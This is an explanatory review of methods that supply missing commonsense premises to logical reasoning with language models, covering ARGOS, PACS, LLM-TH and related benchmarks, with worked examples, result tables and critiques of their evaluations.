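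Better diagnosis of failed translations would help, because "unknown" can mean a missing premise or a bad formula. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for written-out reasoning. It translates each step twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly. If the two versions disagree, or if a failure disappears after a harmless change such as renaming a variable, it attributes the problem to the translation. Otherwise it reports a fault in the reasoning, with evidence such as a case in which the premises hold but the step does not, or a sign that a premise is missing. The comparison can miss a mistake that appears in both translations.

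### Solver or vote

ARGOS can finish with a proof, which uses the added rules as premises, or with a vote, in which the rules are extra lines in the model's prompt. When Cotnareanu and colleagues removed the vote and let the solver work alone with up to 100 proposed rules, ARGOS with Llama 3 8B scored 72% on CLUTRR and 59% on FOLIO.

Without any added rules, the solver had scored 50% and 43%, so it did use the rules as premises on a good number of problems. The ConceptNet systems lacked this kind of evidence. But on FOLIO, 59% is still 12 points below self-consistency, which uses no rules and no solver, and ARGOS's 81% there depends heavily on the vote. Family relations follow strict rules and FOLIO's expert-written sentences don't, which is probably why ARGOS relies more on proofs on CLUTRR.

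Other ablations, in which the researchers switch off one part at a time, give weaker evidence. All used FOLIO and Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full ARGOS | 81% |
| Without the relevance score | 80% |
| Without the common-sense score | 79% |
| Without either score | 79% |
| Conditions picked at random, not from the backbone | 79% |
| Random conditions and no scores | 76% |
| Self-consistency | 71% |

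Each single change reduces the number of correct answers by one or two out of 108, which is too few to rank the parts. Removing everything that controls the quality of the rules reduces it by about five. Even then, ARGOS answers about five more questions correctly than self-consistency, so part of its lead on FOLIO may come from letting the model answer again with any related text in the prompt.

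In a manual check of the reasoning behind correct answers on FOLIO, 85% of ARGOS's chains of reasoning with Llama 3 8B were sound, compared with 72% of the model's unaided chains. Where the solver had settled the question, all the added information was correct, useful and new.

### Sound rules and spoiled answers

On CLUTRR, Cotnareanu and colleagues could check ARGOS's added rules against the full set of family rules behind the test. They put the full set into each problem, added ARGOS's rules, and found that no answer in the test changed. With Llama 3 70B, however, ARGOS changed 147 of the answers that self-consistency had given, 112 from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong.

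On 1,000 problems with a starting accuracy of 69%, these counts give a rescue rate of about 36% and a damage rate of about 5%. The break-even point is near 88%, so if the two rates stayed the same, rules of this quality would still help a model that started well above Llama 3 70B's accuracy on this test.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the system. The logical check is also limited. Once the full family rules prove an answer, no further rule can undo the proof, so for such a problem the check catches only rules that contradict the rest. It also tests only whether rules hold within CLUTRR. For example, CLUTRR needs rules such as "if A is the mother of B, and B is the sister of C, then A is the mother of C." That rule is false for half-sisters who share only a father, but the test includes no half-sisters, so the check would not catch the error.

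A solver ignores a true rule that the proof doesn't need, but a language model still reads it. In their later paper, Cotnareanu and colleagues attribute some of ARGOS's errors to "useless-but-not-wrong" rules, which mislead the model as it writes out its reasoning. ARGOS is likely to add such rules because it never checks a candidate against the question. In 65% of the CLUTRR problems, ARGOS with Llama 3 8B added at least one literal that the proof of the answer required. In the other 35%, the model had to read added rules that contributed nothing a correct proof would use.

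The experiments give some independent support for this explanation. Logic-of-Thought, a 2024 method and another baseline, adds only statements that already follow from the text, such as turning "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", and then takes a vote of 20 answers. If the logic is right, these additions cannot be false, and they contain no new information. With Llama 3 8B, Logic-of-Thought scored about the same as self-consistency on CLUTRR (70% against 69%) but lower on QUAIL (56% against 68%) and on a test of inference between sentences (76% against 96%). Some of the loss may come from mistakes in extracting the logic. Still, the 20-point drop shows that extra lines can easily disturb a small model's vote even when they only restate the text.

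Some of the 35 spoiled answers and some of the 112 corrections must also be due to chance. Running self-consistency twice and counting the answers that change would show how many.

On the hardest CLUTRR problems, those for which ARGOS with Llama 3 8B took eight to ten rounds, ARGOS scored 65% and self-consistency scored 40%. Since 40% is worse than chance on true/false questions, the model was consistently misreading the family relationships, not merely unsure of them. ARGOS's lead depended partly on generating more answers. When the researchers limited it to 20 per problem, the number that self-consistency uses, its score on these problems fell to 54%.

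### Older models and true/false questions

All three language models are now old and small. Cotnareanu and colleagues later tested gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from August 2025, on the reworded FOLIO and QUAIL. It reasoned in words, with no solver or added rules, and they took a vote of its answers. It scored 82% and 80%, about the same as ARGOS with the older Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 80% on each in the same paper. Their comparison doesn't include ARGOS running on gpt-oss-120b, so it doesn't show whether the added rules would still help a newer model.

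Every question in these tests also has a definite answer. The researchers turned CLUTRR into true/false questions by asking about the right relation half the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and they converted QUAIL's multiple-choice questions in a similar way. Their version of the SNLI inference test keeps the entailed and contradicted pairs but drops the neutral ones, where model-written rules did the most harm in Jayaweera and colleagues' experiments.

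ARGOS is never penalized for answering a question that should be left open. Its prompt offers only "true" and "false", and each rule it adds lowers the agreement it needs to stop. Asked whether Harry enjoyed *Walden*, it would keep adding plausible statements about readers and books, then answer true or false. The paper acknowledges that ARGOS can't handle questions whose answer is "maybe". The original FOLIO has such questions, labelled "uncertain", and restoring them would show how often ARGOS invents a premise to answer a question that the text and common sense leave undecided.

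## PACS: reasoning when people's common sense differs

A friend invites you to a birthday party, and the invitation doesn't mention gifts. One guest might bring a gift, reasoning that hosts of birthday parties expect them. Another might not, reasoning that a host who wanted gifts would have mentioned them. Both guests reason correctly from beliefs that are different but reasonable.

Cotnareanu and colleagues use the birthday party to illustrate PACS (Probabilistic Abductive Common-Sense), a system that estimates what most people would conclude. Their earlier system, ARGOS, treats common sense as a single consistent body of facts, but the two guests' beliefs contradict each other.

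Disagreement of this kind is widespread. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts collected judgments from 2,046 people on 4,407 claims. They looked for groups of people who agreed on every claim in some set, and most of the groups they found had few people or few claims. Each person rated only 50 claims and a trained model predicted the rest, so the groups depend partly on predicted ratings. Agreement was highest on plain factual claims about the physical world, and race and political leaning mattered little.

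### What PACS estimates

Let S be the stated premises, c the claim, and L(R) everything that a person R believes. Cotnareanu and colleagues define the abductive probability of c as follows:

AP(S, c) = the share of people R for whom S and L(R) together entail c

PACS answers "true" if its estimate of this share is above one half, and "false" otherwise.

The definition covers every human being, but the derivation counts only people whose beliefs settle the question, which excludes anyone who would answer "it depends on the host". If 30 guests in 100 say yes, 20 say no and 50 say it depends, the share saying yes is 30% under the definition and 60% under the derivation, so the answer changes from "false" to "true".

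The definition also makes truth a matter of majority opinion, which suits the gift question because customs are largely what people expect of one another. The definition works less well for the arctic fox example, because people's beliefs don't affect how much sunlight white fur absorbs.

### Drawing beliefs one at a time

Nobody can write down everything a person believes, so PACS samples beliefs one at a time from a language model. In the derivation, a solver checks after each belief whether the premises and the beliefs so far settle the claim. Once they do, sampling stops and the result counts as one person's answer. In classical logic, stopping early doesn't affect the answer, because further beliefs can't remove a conclusion. But if people hold "guests bring gifts" as a default rule, stopping early can give the wrong answer, since sampling may stop before it reaches an exception.

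The order in which PACS asks about beliefs doesn't change the share either, so it can try to choose the order that finishes soonest. It does so with a score, where lower is better:

score = (assignments still possible) × (statements still open) + 1

An assignment marks every statement in the problem as true or false. A statement is open if the premises and beliefs don't yet fix its value. The formula assumes a worst case in which each new belief fixes only one statement, and it assumes that all the remaining outcomes are equally likely, which Cotnareanu and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

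Suppose, in an invented version of the gift problem, that three statements are open: the host expects gifts, a gift would embarrass the other guests, and the guest should bring a gift. There are 2³ = 8 assignments, so the score is 8 × 3 + 1 = 25. The model proposes two beliefs:

- "Hosts of birthday parties expect gifts" fixes the first statement. It leaves 4 assignments and 2 open statements, for a score of 9.
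- "If the host expects a gift, the guest should bring one" fixes nothing, and rules out only the 2 assignments in which the host expects a gift and the guest should not bring one. It leaves 6 assignments and 3 open statements, for a score of 19.

PACS prefers the first belief. Adding the second one afterwards settles the question, and the path ends. Five such paths might look like this:

| Path | Beliefs drawn | Should the guest bring a gift? |
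|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosts of birthday parties expect gifts. If the host expects a gift, the guest should bring one. | True |
| 2 | Guests should bring a gift to every birthday party. | True |
| 3 | If the invitation doesn't mention gifts, the host doesn't expect them. If the host doesn't expect a gift, there is no need to bring one. | False |
| 4 | If the invitation doesn't mention gifts, some guests will bring none, and a gift would embarrass them. Nobody should bring a gift that embarrasses the other guests. | False |
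| 5 | If the invitation doesn't mention gifts, the guest should bring one anyway. | True |

Three of the five paths end in "True", so the estimate is 0.6 and PACS answers "true". Five is a small sample. If only 40% of people thought the guest should bring a gift, five independent draws would still produce a majority in favor 32% of the time. The 0.6 estimate is more useful here than the answer "true", because a guest would want to know that about two in five people disagree.

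### From the derivation to the program

The program departs from the derivation in ways that could distort the share. In the derivation, PACS chooses which subject to ask a person about next, and chance decides what the person believes about it. In the program, the language model writes several complete beliefs and PACS keeps the ones with the best scores, so it is choosing among people's answers. In the gift example, "guests should bring a gift to every birthday party" scores 9 and "if a gift would embarrass the others, the guest should not bring one" scores 19, where lower is better. People who reach "no" through the second belief are therefore less likely to enter the sample than people who reach "yes" in one step, which tilts the vote towards the answer with the shorter proof.

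The paths also share many of their steps, which reduces computation but means they are not independent samples. The program saves a path when the model writes "Final Answer", which the model can do before the formulas determine an answer.

The formulas can also make a claim follow too easily. In an example from the paper's appendix, a narrator lets her daughter walk out alone, and the claim to judge is that she does so because the girl is old enough to go to the bus stop with her friends. The translation turns this claim into "if she is old enough, she walks out alone". An if-then statement is true whenever its second part is, and "she walks out alone" is already a premise, so the claim would follow without any added belief, whatever reason it gave. The model adds beliefs about growing up anyway, and reverses one of them, turning "children become independent as they get older" into "if she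 is independent, she is getting older".

### Results

Cotnareanu and colleagues tested PACS on the reworded FOLIO, on QUAIL, and on CosmosQA, another reading-comprehension test that they converted to true/false questions.

| Test | Model | Self-consistency | ARGOS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, reworded | Llama 3 8B | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| QUAIL | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| CosmosQA | Llama 3 8B | 80% | 82% | 82% |
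| FOLIO, reworded | Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| QUAIL | Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| CosmosQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 90% | 91% |

With Llama 3 8B on FOLIO, the 95% intervals are 79–85% for PACS and 75–81% for ARGOS. They overlap, so the four-point lead could be luck. The intervals are about as wide as a test of 500 questions would give, but the reworded FOLIO in the ARGOS paper had 108. If PACS was tested on the same 108 questions, its lead is about four questions. Its lead over self-consistency is firmer, as is its eight-point lead over ARGOS with the larger model.

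PACS must have corrected at least 38% of self-consistency's errors on FOLIO with Llama 3 8B, and at least a third on QUAIL. Cotnareanu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unknown what share of self-consistency's correct answers PACS got wrong.

PACS shows no clear gain on CosmosQA. Cotnareanu and colleagues suggest that its questions need fewer steps, and they found more translation mistakes there. A rival search method ranks steps by how new and informative their wording is, without using a solver. It tied with PACS on CosmosQA with the smaller model and came within two points of it on QUAIL with the larger one. The solver's contribution is clearest on FOLIO, where PACS led this method by eight to ten points.

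The paper also compares PACS with gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning model that scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL by majority vote. PACS matched those scores even with the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and beat them by six and four points with Llama 3.3 70B. Cotnareanu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b without PACS, explaining that step-by-step search is hard to apply to reasoning models because they tend to outline the whole argument in an unstructured way before answering. It is therefore unclear whether PACS would improve a stronger model.

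### Whether one model can stand in for a population

The accuracy scores can't be evidence for the truth of the framework's "underlying assumptions", although Cotnareanu and colleagues take their results that way. Every question in these tests has one correct label, so PACS gets the same score whether 55% or 95% of its paths reach that label. Testing the percentage itself would require asking people the same questions.

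The paper also reports that PACS found no path to the right answer on 3% of FOLIO problems, compared with 6% for self-consistency, and it connects this with the diversity of beliefs that PACS allows. But there are only two possible answers, so a program that flipped a coin at the end of each path would almost always reach the right one at least once.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) tested whether one model can imitate a population. They used the survey of 2,046 people, who had answered whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most others would. The researchers asked 35 models the same two questions. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they treated this as an imaginary population in which 90% of people say yes. They then scored each statement on how much the population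 agreed about it and how well its members predicted the majority view.

When the researchers randomly split the people into two halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best model's scores correlated at 0.43 with the human sample's. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4o and −0.06 for Llama 3 8B, a version of which PACS uses.

Many of the models produced overconfident populations, with scores bunched near 0 or 100%, whereas people are often split. For example, 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence comes from the later stages of training, which reward a model for settling on one preferred answer.

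The comparison with PACS is indirect, because PACS samples whole chains of reasoning, which may vary more than a single yes or no, and most of the 35 models are now old. Still, there is no evidence that a 60% vote among PACS's paths means that 60% of people would agree, and the result for Llama 3 8B is a reason to doubt it. Until someone checks the vote shares against a survey, it is safer to regard PACS as a good way to search for short proofs and take a vote.

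### A test that rewards a false premise

PACS made its largest gains on the reworded FOLIO, so the way that test was built matters. Annotators picked phrases at random and replaced them with equivalent ones, so that each problem needed at least one new rule to connect the two wordings. Cotnareanu and colleagues reworded problems rather than deleting rules because some of FOLIO's rules are not common sense, and no system could be expected to restore them. The annotators rejected problems with no easy replacement and discarded those where the change made no difference to the proof.

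In one of their examples, "NBA player" becomes "pro basketball player". In another, "professor" becomes "teacher" in parts of a problem, and the missing rule is:

for every x, x is a professor if and only if x is a teacher

The rule is false as a statement about the world, because most schoolteachers are not professors. Whether a problem needs the false half of the rule, that all teachers are professors, depends on which phrase the annotator changed. Suppose a text states that every professor has a doctorate and that Ana is a professor. If the annotator changes the second sentence to call Ana a teacher, a solver can conclude that she has a doctorate only by assuming that all teachers are professors. If the annotator instead changes the first sentence to say that every teacher has a doctorate, the solver needs only the claim that professors are teachers, which is nearly true.

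In the first case, a careful system would answer "unknown" and be marked wrong. A system that accepts "all teachers are professors" would be marked correct, but if it applied that rule to a question about a primary school, it would wrongly conclude that all the teachers have doctorates.

A reader of the original problem could reasonably take "teacher" and "professor" as two names for the same people. In that case, the missing premise describes only how that text uses its words, and the system should discard it afterwards. The gain on FOLIO may therefore reflect skill at matching synonyms more than knowledge of the world. Sorting the problems by the direction of the missing rule would help to separate the two, but the code released with the ARGOS paper does not include the reworded texts.

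### When the text contradicts common sense

The opposite failure occurs when a text describes an unusual world and the model's common sense overrides it. In one FOLIO problem that confused ARGOS, everything on the counter is orange juice or apple juice, and the coke is on the counter. Juices on the counter are drinks, and drinks on the counter are edible. If the coke is not apple juice, it is not edible. Apple juice on the counter is sweet. The task is to decide whether the coke is edible and sweet.

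The answer is yes. If the coke were orange juice and not apple juice, it would be both edible and not edible. So it must be apple juice, which makes it edible and sweet. Adding the obvious fact that coke is not apple juice makes the problem contradictory.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, measured how often this kind of conflict misleads language models. They built CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 arguments, from chains of categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Half of the arguments are valid. Independently of validity, half have believable conclusions and half have unbelievable ones, such as "some cats are not felines". The researchers told the models to judge only whether the conclusion follows. They tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five other datasets.

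On valid arguments, the models were right 72% of the time when the conclusion matched their prior knowledge and 58% when it didn't. The table breaks this down, with averages calculated from the paper's scores for each model. KNOT consists of passages that contradict known facts.

| Test | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 95.7% | 68.5% | 27 |
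| LogicBench | 81.5% | 63.7% | 18 |
| FOLIO | 88.5% | 73.1% | 15 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 32.3% | 19.1% | 13 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6% | 71.3% | 4 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts | 58.9% | 54.7% | 4 |

The gaps behind this average differ in size and reliability. Only the syllogisms and CounterLogic came with labels for which conclusions are believable. For the other tests, the researchers had the models judge believability, so those gaps are less reliable. CounterLogic, the set designed to isolate the effect, shows one of the smallest gaps. Its gap was minimal for arguments of the form "if A then B; A; so B" but about 32 points for "A or B; not A; so B". Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap.

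The two reasoning models in the study had almost no gap on syllogisms. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7% on both kinds, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.6% and 97.6%. On FOLIO, both still had gaps of about 15 points.

Joishy and colleagues also tried a remedy called Flag & Reason. The model first answers whether the conclusion is factually correct, then judges in a second message whether it follows. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting both questions in one message did not help. On syllogisms, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 99.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. The distilled DeepSeek model lost accuracy on four of the six tests.

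A system that supplies premises can use the same separation, first checking whether a belief is generally true and then using the solver to check whether it is consistent with the text. PACS needs this second check more than most systems because its definition requires each person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but doesn't require them to be consistent with the text. Someone who believes that coke is not apple juice, contradicting the text, would therefore count as entailing both the claim about the coke and its negation. A belief that contradicts the text also leaves no possible assignments, so its score is 0 + 1 = 1, the best possible score. Unless the program rejects such beliefs before scoring them, the search will favour them.

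## LLM-TH: reasoning over a knowledge base with repairable links

ARGOS and PACS write new rules for each problem. Many organisations instead keep a large knowledge base of facts and rules and ask it thousands of questions. The missing premise is then often a link between two wordings. For example, someone asks whether they can take a "road trip" between two towns, but the knowledge base only has rules about where people can "drive". A solver treats the two phrases as unrelated, so it cannot prove an answer.

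*LLM-Based Typed Hyperresolution for Commonsense Reasoning with Knowledge Bases* (Toroghi, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-TH, a program that uses a small language model to judge whether one phrase entails another. Each judgement appears as a separate step in the proof, so a person who finds a wrong one can overrule it for all later questions.

### Resolution and theory resolution

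Resolution is a rule of proof that works on clauses, which are statements joined by "or". An if-then rule becomes a clause when we negate its condition. "If the stew is spicy, Ana will like it" turns into "the stew is not spicy, or Ana will like it". Take two clauses:

1. The stew is spicy.
2. The stew is not spicy, or Ana will like it.

Resolution cancels "spicy" against "not spicy" and leaves "Ana will like it". In general, it derives "A or C" from "A or B" and "not B or C". This is valid because A must be true if B is false, and C must be true if B is true.

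To prove a claim, a program adds the claim's negation to the premises and resolves clauses until nothing is left, which means it has found a contradiction. Here it adds "Ana will not like it". Resolving this with clause 2 leaves "the stew is not spicy", and resolving that with clause 1 leaves nothing. The premises contradict the negated claim, so they entail the claim.

Ordinary resolution cancels two statements only if their wording matches. If the menu describes the stew as one that "packs some heat", the proof stops. Theory resolution, which Mark Stickel described in 1985, uses an outside program to check whether two differently worded statements cannot both be true. LLM-TH uses a language model as that program. If the model classifies "packs some heat" as entailing "spicy", then "packs some heat" conflicts with "not spicy", and the two cancel.

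LLM-TH scores entailment only in the direction it needs. A stored fact that someone is a mother can satisfy a question about whether she is a woman, but the reverse step is the mistake the language model made with the woman and the girl. The main experiments used a version of BART trained on natural language inference. It has 406 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the largest competing model.

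LLM-TRes, a 2024 system by some of the same researchers, already used a language model for theory resolution, but it handled only small knowledge bases and statements about one thing at a time, such as "this dish is souvlaki". It had no predicates for relations between two things, such as a town's location in a country, and most facts in a knowledge graph are relations.

### A proof about a road trip

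One of the paper's examples asks whether someone can take a road trip between Ryam Frolovskiy, in Russia, and Biyabanak, in Iran. The store contains both locations. It also records that Iran borders Azerbaijan and that Azerbaijan borders Russia. Its rules amount to the following:

- Countries that share a land border are connected by land.
- If one country is connected by land to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is connected to the third.
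- People can drive between two places if the countries they are in are connected by land.

No rule mentions road trips. The proof goes as follows.

1. LLM-TH starts from the negated question, "nobody can take a road trip between these places".
2. The entailment model gives a score of 0.994 to the link from "can drive between" to "can take a road trip between". LLM-TH therefore cancels the negated question against the conclusion of the driving rule, which leaves the negation of that rule's conditions.
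3. The stored locations fill in the countries, leaving "Iran and Russia are not connected by land".
4. The other two rules reduce this to "there is no country that borders both Iran and Russia". The facts about Azerbaijan contradict it, and the proof is complete.

The "hyperresolution" in the paper's title means cancelling several statements in one step, as when the two facts about Azerbaijan cancel together.

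Llama 3 70B answered the same question from retrieved rules and facts, but the search failed to return the location of Ryam Frolovskiy. With worked examples in its prompt, the model guessed Russia from the name and cited a rule, absent from the knowledge base, that Iran and Russia are connected by land. Its final answer was still correct. Without worked examples, it assumed that Ryam Frolovskiy was in Belarus and answered "no".

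In a store with tens of thousands of rules, LLM-TH also has to decide which clause to try next. It ranks the candidates by three scores, in this order:

- **Type.** Each variable in a rule has a type, such as country or bacterium. A rule about small vehicles is unlikely to help with a question about small animals, so it gets a low type score. The entailment model supplies this score too.
- **Entailment.** A step between identical wordings scores 1, and any other step gets the model's probability. The program multiplies the scores along the proof, so the road-trip proof scores 0.994 overall.
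- **Length.** Among proofs that tie on the other scores, the shortest comes first.

Using types reduced the number of steps needed to find an answer by almost half.

### Two wrong links and their repair

A user asks for "a Mediterranean fish recipe that packs some heat". The candidates include Fiery Trout Souvlaki with Lime and Mustard-Flavored Sicilian Cuttlefish. The trout is the right choice because souvlaki is a Greek dish and cuttlefish are molluscs, not fish. But the entailment model gave a low score to "souvlaki" entailing "Mediterranean" and a high score to "cuttlefish" entailing "fish".

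The scores in this table are invented, to show how two such errors affect the ranking.

| Recipe | Packs some heat | Mediterranean | Fish | Product | Product after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout souvlaki | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Sicilian cuttlefish | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0 |

LLM-TH keeps two lists of corrections, which the paper calls repair axioms. Links on the "intended" list always score 1 and those on the "forbidden" list 0. Adding "souvlaki entails Mediterranean" to the intended list raises the trout's product to 0.93. Adding "cuttlefish entails fish" to the forbidden list lowers the cuttlefish's product to 0.

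With these numbers, either repair alone would rank the trout first. Someone who stopped once the recommendation was right could leave the other error in place, and it would affect the next request for fish.

Toroghi and colleagues prove two results. A proof that uses an intended link ranks ahead of the same proof with the model's own score for that link, because an intended link scores 1, higher than any probability the model assigns. A proof that uses a forbidden link gets an entailment score of 0, because the score is a product and the forbidden link contributes a zero. Prompting offers no such guarantee, since telling a language model that cuttlefish are not fish may not change its next answer.

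However, each guarantee covers only one pair of phrases, so forbidding the link from "cuttlefish" to "fish" does nothing about "squid". The guarantees also don't ensure a right answer, because a repaired proof can still rank below a faulty proof of a different conclusion. The ranking compares type scores before entailment scores, so taken literally, it would put a proof that uses a forbidden link and has a type score of 1 ahead of a sound proof with a type score of 0.99. The paper advises avoiding proofs that score 0, so in practice the program should discard them.

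The lists also don't correct errors in the stored rules. In one example, the question is whether the antibiotic sulfadiazine resolves infections caused by Rhodospirillaceae, a family of gram-negative bacteria. According to one stored rule, a drug that treats gram-negative bacteria works against all of them. This is false because many strains of *E. coli* are resistant to sulfadiazine. LLM-TH still answered "yes" with an entailment score of 0.981. The score measures only how well "disinfects" matches "resolves an infection caused by", so a high score doesn't mean the answer is safe to act on.

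Someone must also notice the error and know the right correction. SymDiag, the diagnostic system by Cui and colleagues, could do part of this work, because it automatically locates the faulty step and uses the evidence to guide a repair. A person would still have to check that the proposed premise is true before adding it to a list that the program does not check.

### Results on three tasks

The first test, Recipe-MPR, has 500 requests like the one for fish, each with five recipes to choose from and no separate knowledge base. The other two tests combine handwritten rules with facts from Wikidata. One has more than 32,000 rules about living things, food, vehicles, medicine and sport, with 1,000 true/false questions that take two to seven steps to answer. The other has more than 12,000 rules about geography and 500 questions.

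The researchers compared LLM-TH with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral, which reasoned in words. On the two tests with a knowledge base, these models could also use retrieved rules. The researchers imitated an incomplete knowledge base by deleting one rule that each question's proof needed, such as the rule that links disinfecting to resolving an infection. The table gives the best result among the four models in each condition. "Perfect retrieval" means that the prompt contained every remaining rule and fact in the proof.

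| Test | LLM-TH | Best language model | Best with perfect retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 84% | 91% | – |
| Mixed subjects, complete store | 100% | 86% | – |
| Geography, complete store | 100% | 91% | – |
| Mixed subjects, one rule deleted | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Geography, one rule deleted | 95% | 68% | 89% |

The two perfect scores are unsurprising because, when the store contains every rule in matching words, LLM-TH performs ordinary resolution and doesn't need the entailment model. Prover9, the program that LINC uses, crashed on the larger store. On geography it answered only 5% of the questions correctly within the time that LLM-TH needed, even with everything translated by hand. The complete-store results therefore show that LLM-TH searches a large store efficiently.

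The deleted-rule results bear more directly on missing premises. When the language models receive the right passages, LLM-TH's lead shrinks from 20 points to three on mixed subjects and from 27 to six on geography. The language models therefore mostly had trouble finding the facts. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so a current model with good retrieval might well match LLM-TH.

These accuracy figures also don't show how many wrong links the entailment model accepted. Links can complete failed proofs of true statements, but wrong links can also lead to proofs of false ones. Separate scores for true and false questions would show how often each happens.

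On recipes, LLM-TH scored seven points below Llama 3 70B, but its reasoning was more often sound. The researchers examined 20 correct answers from each system and found no errors in 18 of LLM-TH's proofs. Llama had the best result among the other models, with 14 error-free explanations. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

Accuracy fell sharply on the mixed-subject test when the researchers deleted several rules per question. With one rule missing, the entailment model had to link "earned revenue in" a country to "submitted tax forms in" it. With three missing, it had to link "played in" to "submitted tax forms in". This requires inferring that a professional athlete earns money where the club is and therefore pays tax there, which small entailment models can't do in one step.

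Replacing BART with Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned in words before giving a score from 0 to 1, restored most of the accuracy. But the proof then contains a single link from "played in" to "submitted tax forms in", with the athlete's contract, earnings and tax status reflected only in its score. The link is false for amateurs, and someone who found the error could only allow or forbid the whole link, so LLM-TH would be much less repairable.

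### Questions about obscure people and places

Some questions require both a recorded fact and a commonsense rule. One example is whether the council members Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were in office. Answering it requires their dates, which a knowledge graph can supply, and the rule that people can meet only if both are alive at the same time, which the graph lacks. A language model can supply the rule but may not have the dates.

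*Right for Right Reasons* (Toroghi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents R3, a system in which the language model states the commonsense rule explicitly and every factual step has to rest on a triple from the knowledge graph. R3 outperformed earlier methods at answering questions, checking claims and matching preferences, and it invented fewer facts and made fewer reasoning errors. Unlike LLM-TH, which judges links between phrases, R3 writes out a whole rule that a reader can check.

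*CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) measures how much the fame of a person or place matters. It rewrites 3,300 true/false questions and claims from two existing tests, replacing famous subjects, such as Barack Obama and François Mitterrand, with obscure ones. Each rewritten item comes with the Wikidata facts and the commonsense rule needed to answer it.

The accuracy of OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, fell from 86% to 68% on the questions and from 93% to 73% on the claims. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 84% to 42% on the claims, partly because it declined to answer 29% of them. The o1 model answered 94% of the obscure questions, but 28% of those answers were wrong.

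Missing facts explain only part of the drop. In a manual check of the questions, the share of o1's factual statements that Wikidata supported fell from 95% to 69%, and its score for sound reasoning fell from 100% to 83%. However, some rewritten questions also require an extra reasoning step, for instance because they name a person born in a city instead of the city itself. The original questions had been public for years, so the models may have seen their answers in training. The drop is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of obscurity.

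Two systems that connect a language model to a knowledge graph did much worse. KGR, which corrects a model's draft claims against the graph, scored 13% on the obscure questions but answered only 17% of them, so about three-quarters of its answers were right, a slightly higher share than o1's. The questions it answered may have been easier than average, but its score was low mainly because it left most questions unanswered.

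*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) moved from true/false questions to explanations. Its test has 15,000 questions, such as why the German politician Katarina Barley wouldn't need a visa to attend the 2024 Champions League final in London. GPT-5.1 proposed commonsense rules, two people checked them, and a program filled in names from Wikidata. A question can have several right answers. For example, Barley could visit without a visa as a German citizen, but she is also a British citizen.

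The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o, acting as judge, matched to a listed explanation. The researchers split the test in half by how many Wikidata facts mention the people and places in each question.

| System | Less-documented half | Better-documented half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with KGR | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
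| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The list includes only explanations that both annotators found, and the judge marks any other explanation wrong, even if it is valid. The scores therefore probably understate how often the models were right.

Each language model scores about half a point to four points lower on the less-documented half, a much smaller drop than in CoLoTa. Here both halves use the same commonsense rules, so the comparison is cleaner. The better-documented half may still contain many people that the models know little about, which would narrow the gap. Correcting GPT-5.1's claims against Wikidata lowered its score by 0.9 points on one half and raised it by 1.8 on the other, so if the corrections fixed some answers, they made nearly as many others wrong.

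### Contradictory facts and restricted writing

Large knowledge bases tend to acquire contradictions, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Paraconsistent logics block that step, so a contradiction affects only the statements connected with it. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) combines a logic of this kind with a language model that judges separately whether it can verify each basic statement and whether it can refute it.

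A statement counts as true if the model can verify but not refute it, and as false if the model can refute but not verify it. If the model can do both, its knowledge is contradictory, and if it can do neither, its knowledge is incomplete. The model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts, which a single true-or-false question would not have shown.

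On two sets of factual questions, asking both ways raised the model's score for judging answers by about six points but left more answers undecided. The researchers then applied the method to a store of 228 statements about medicines, from which the program inferred 712 more. It flagged 92 contradictions, including inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, while the rest of the store remained usable.

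LLM-TH's search has no such check and would treat the false rule about gram-negative bacteria as certain. But a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, and a person still has to find which statement to remove. The method also can't detect an error that the language model shares with the store.

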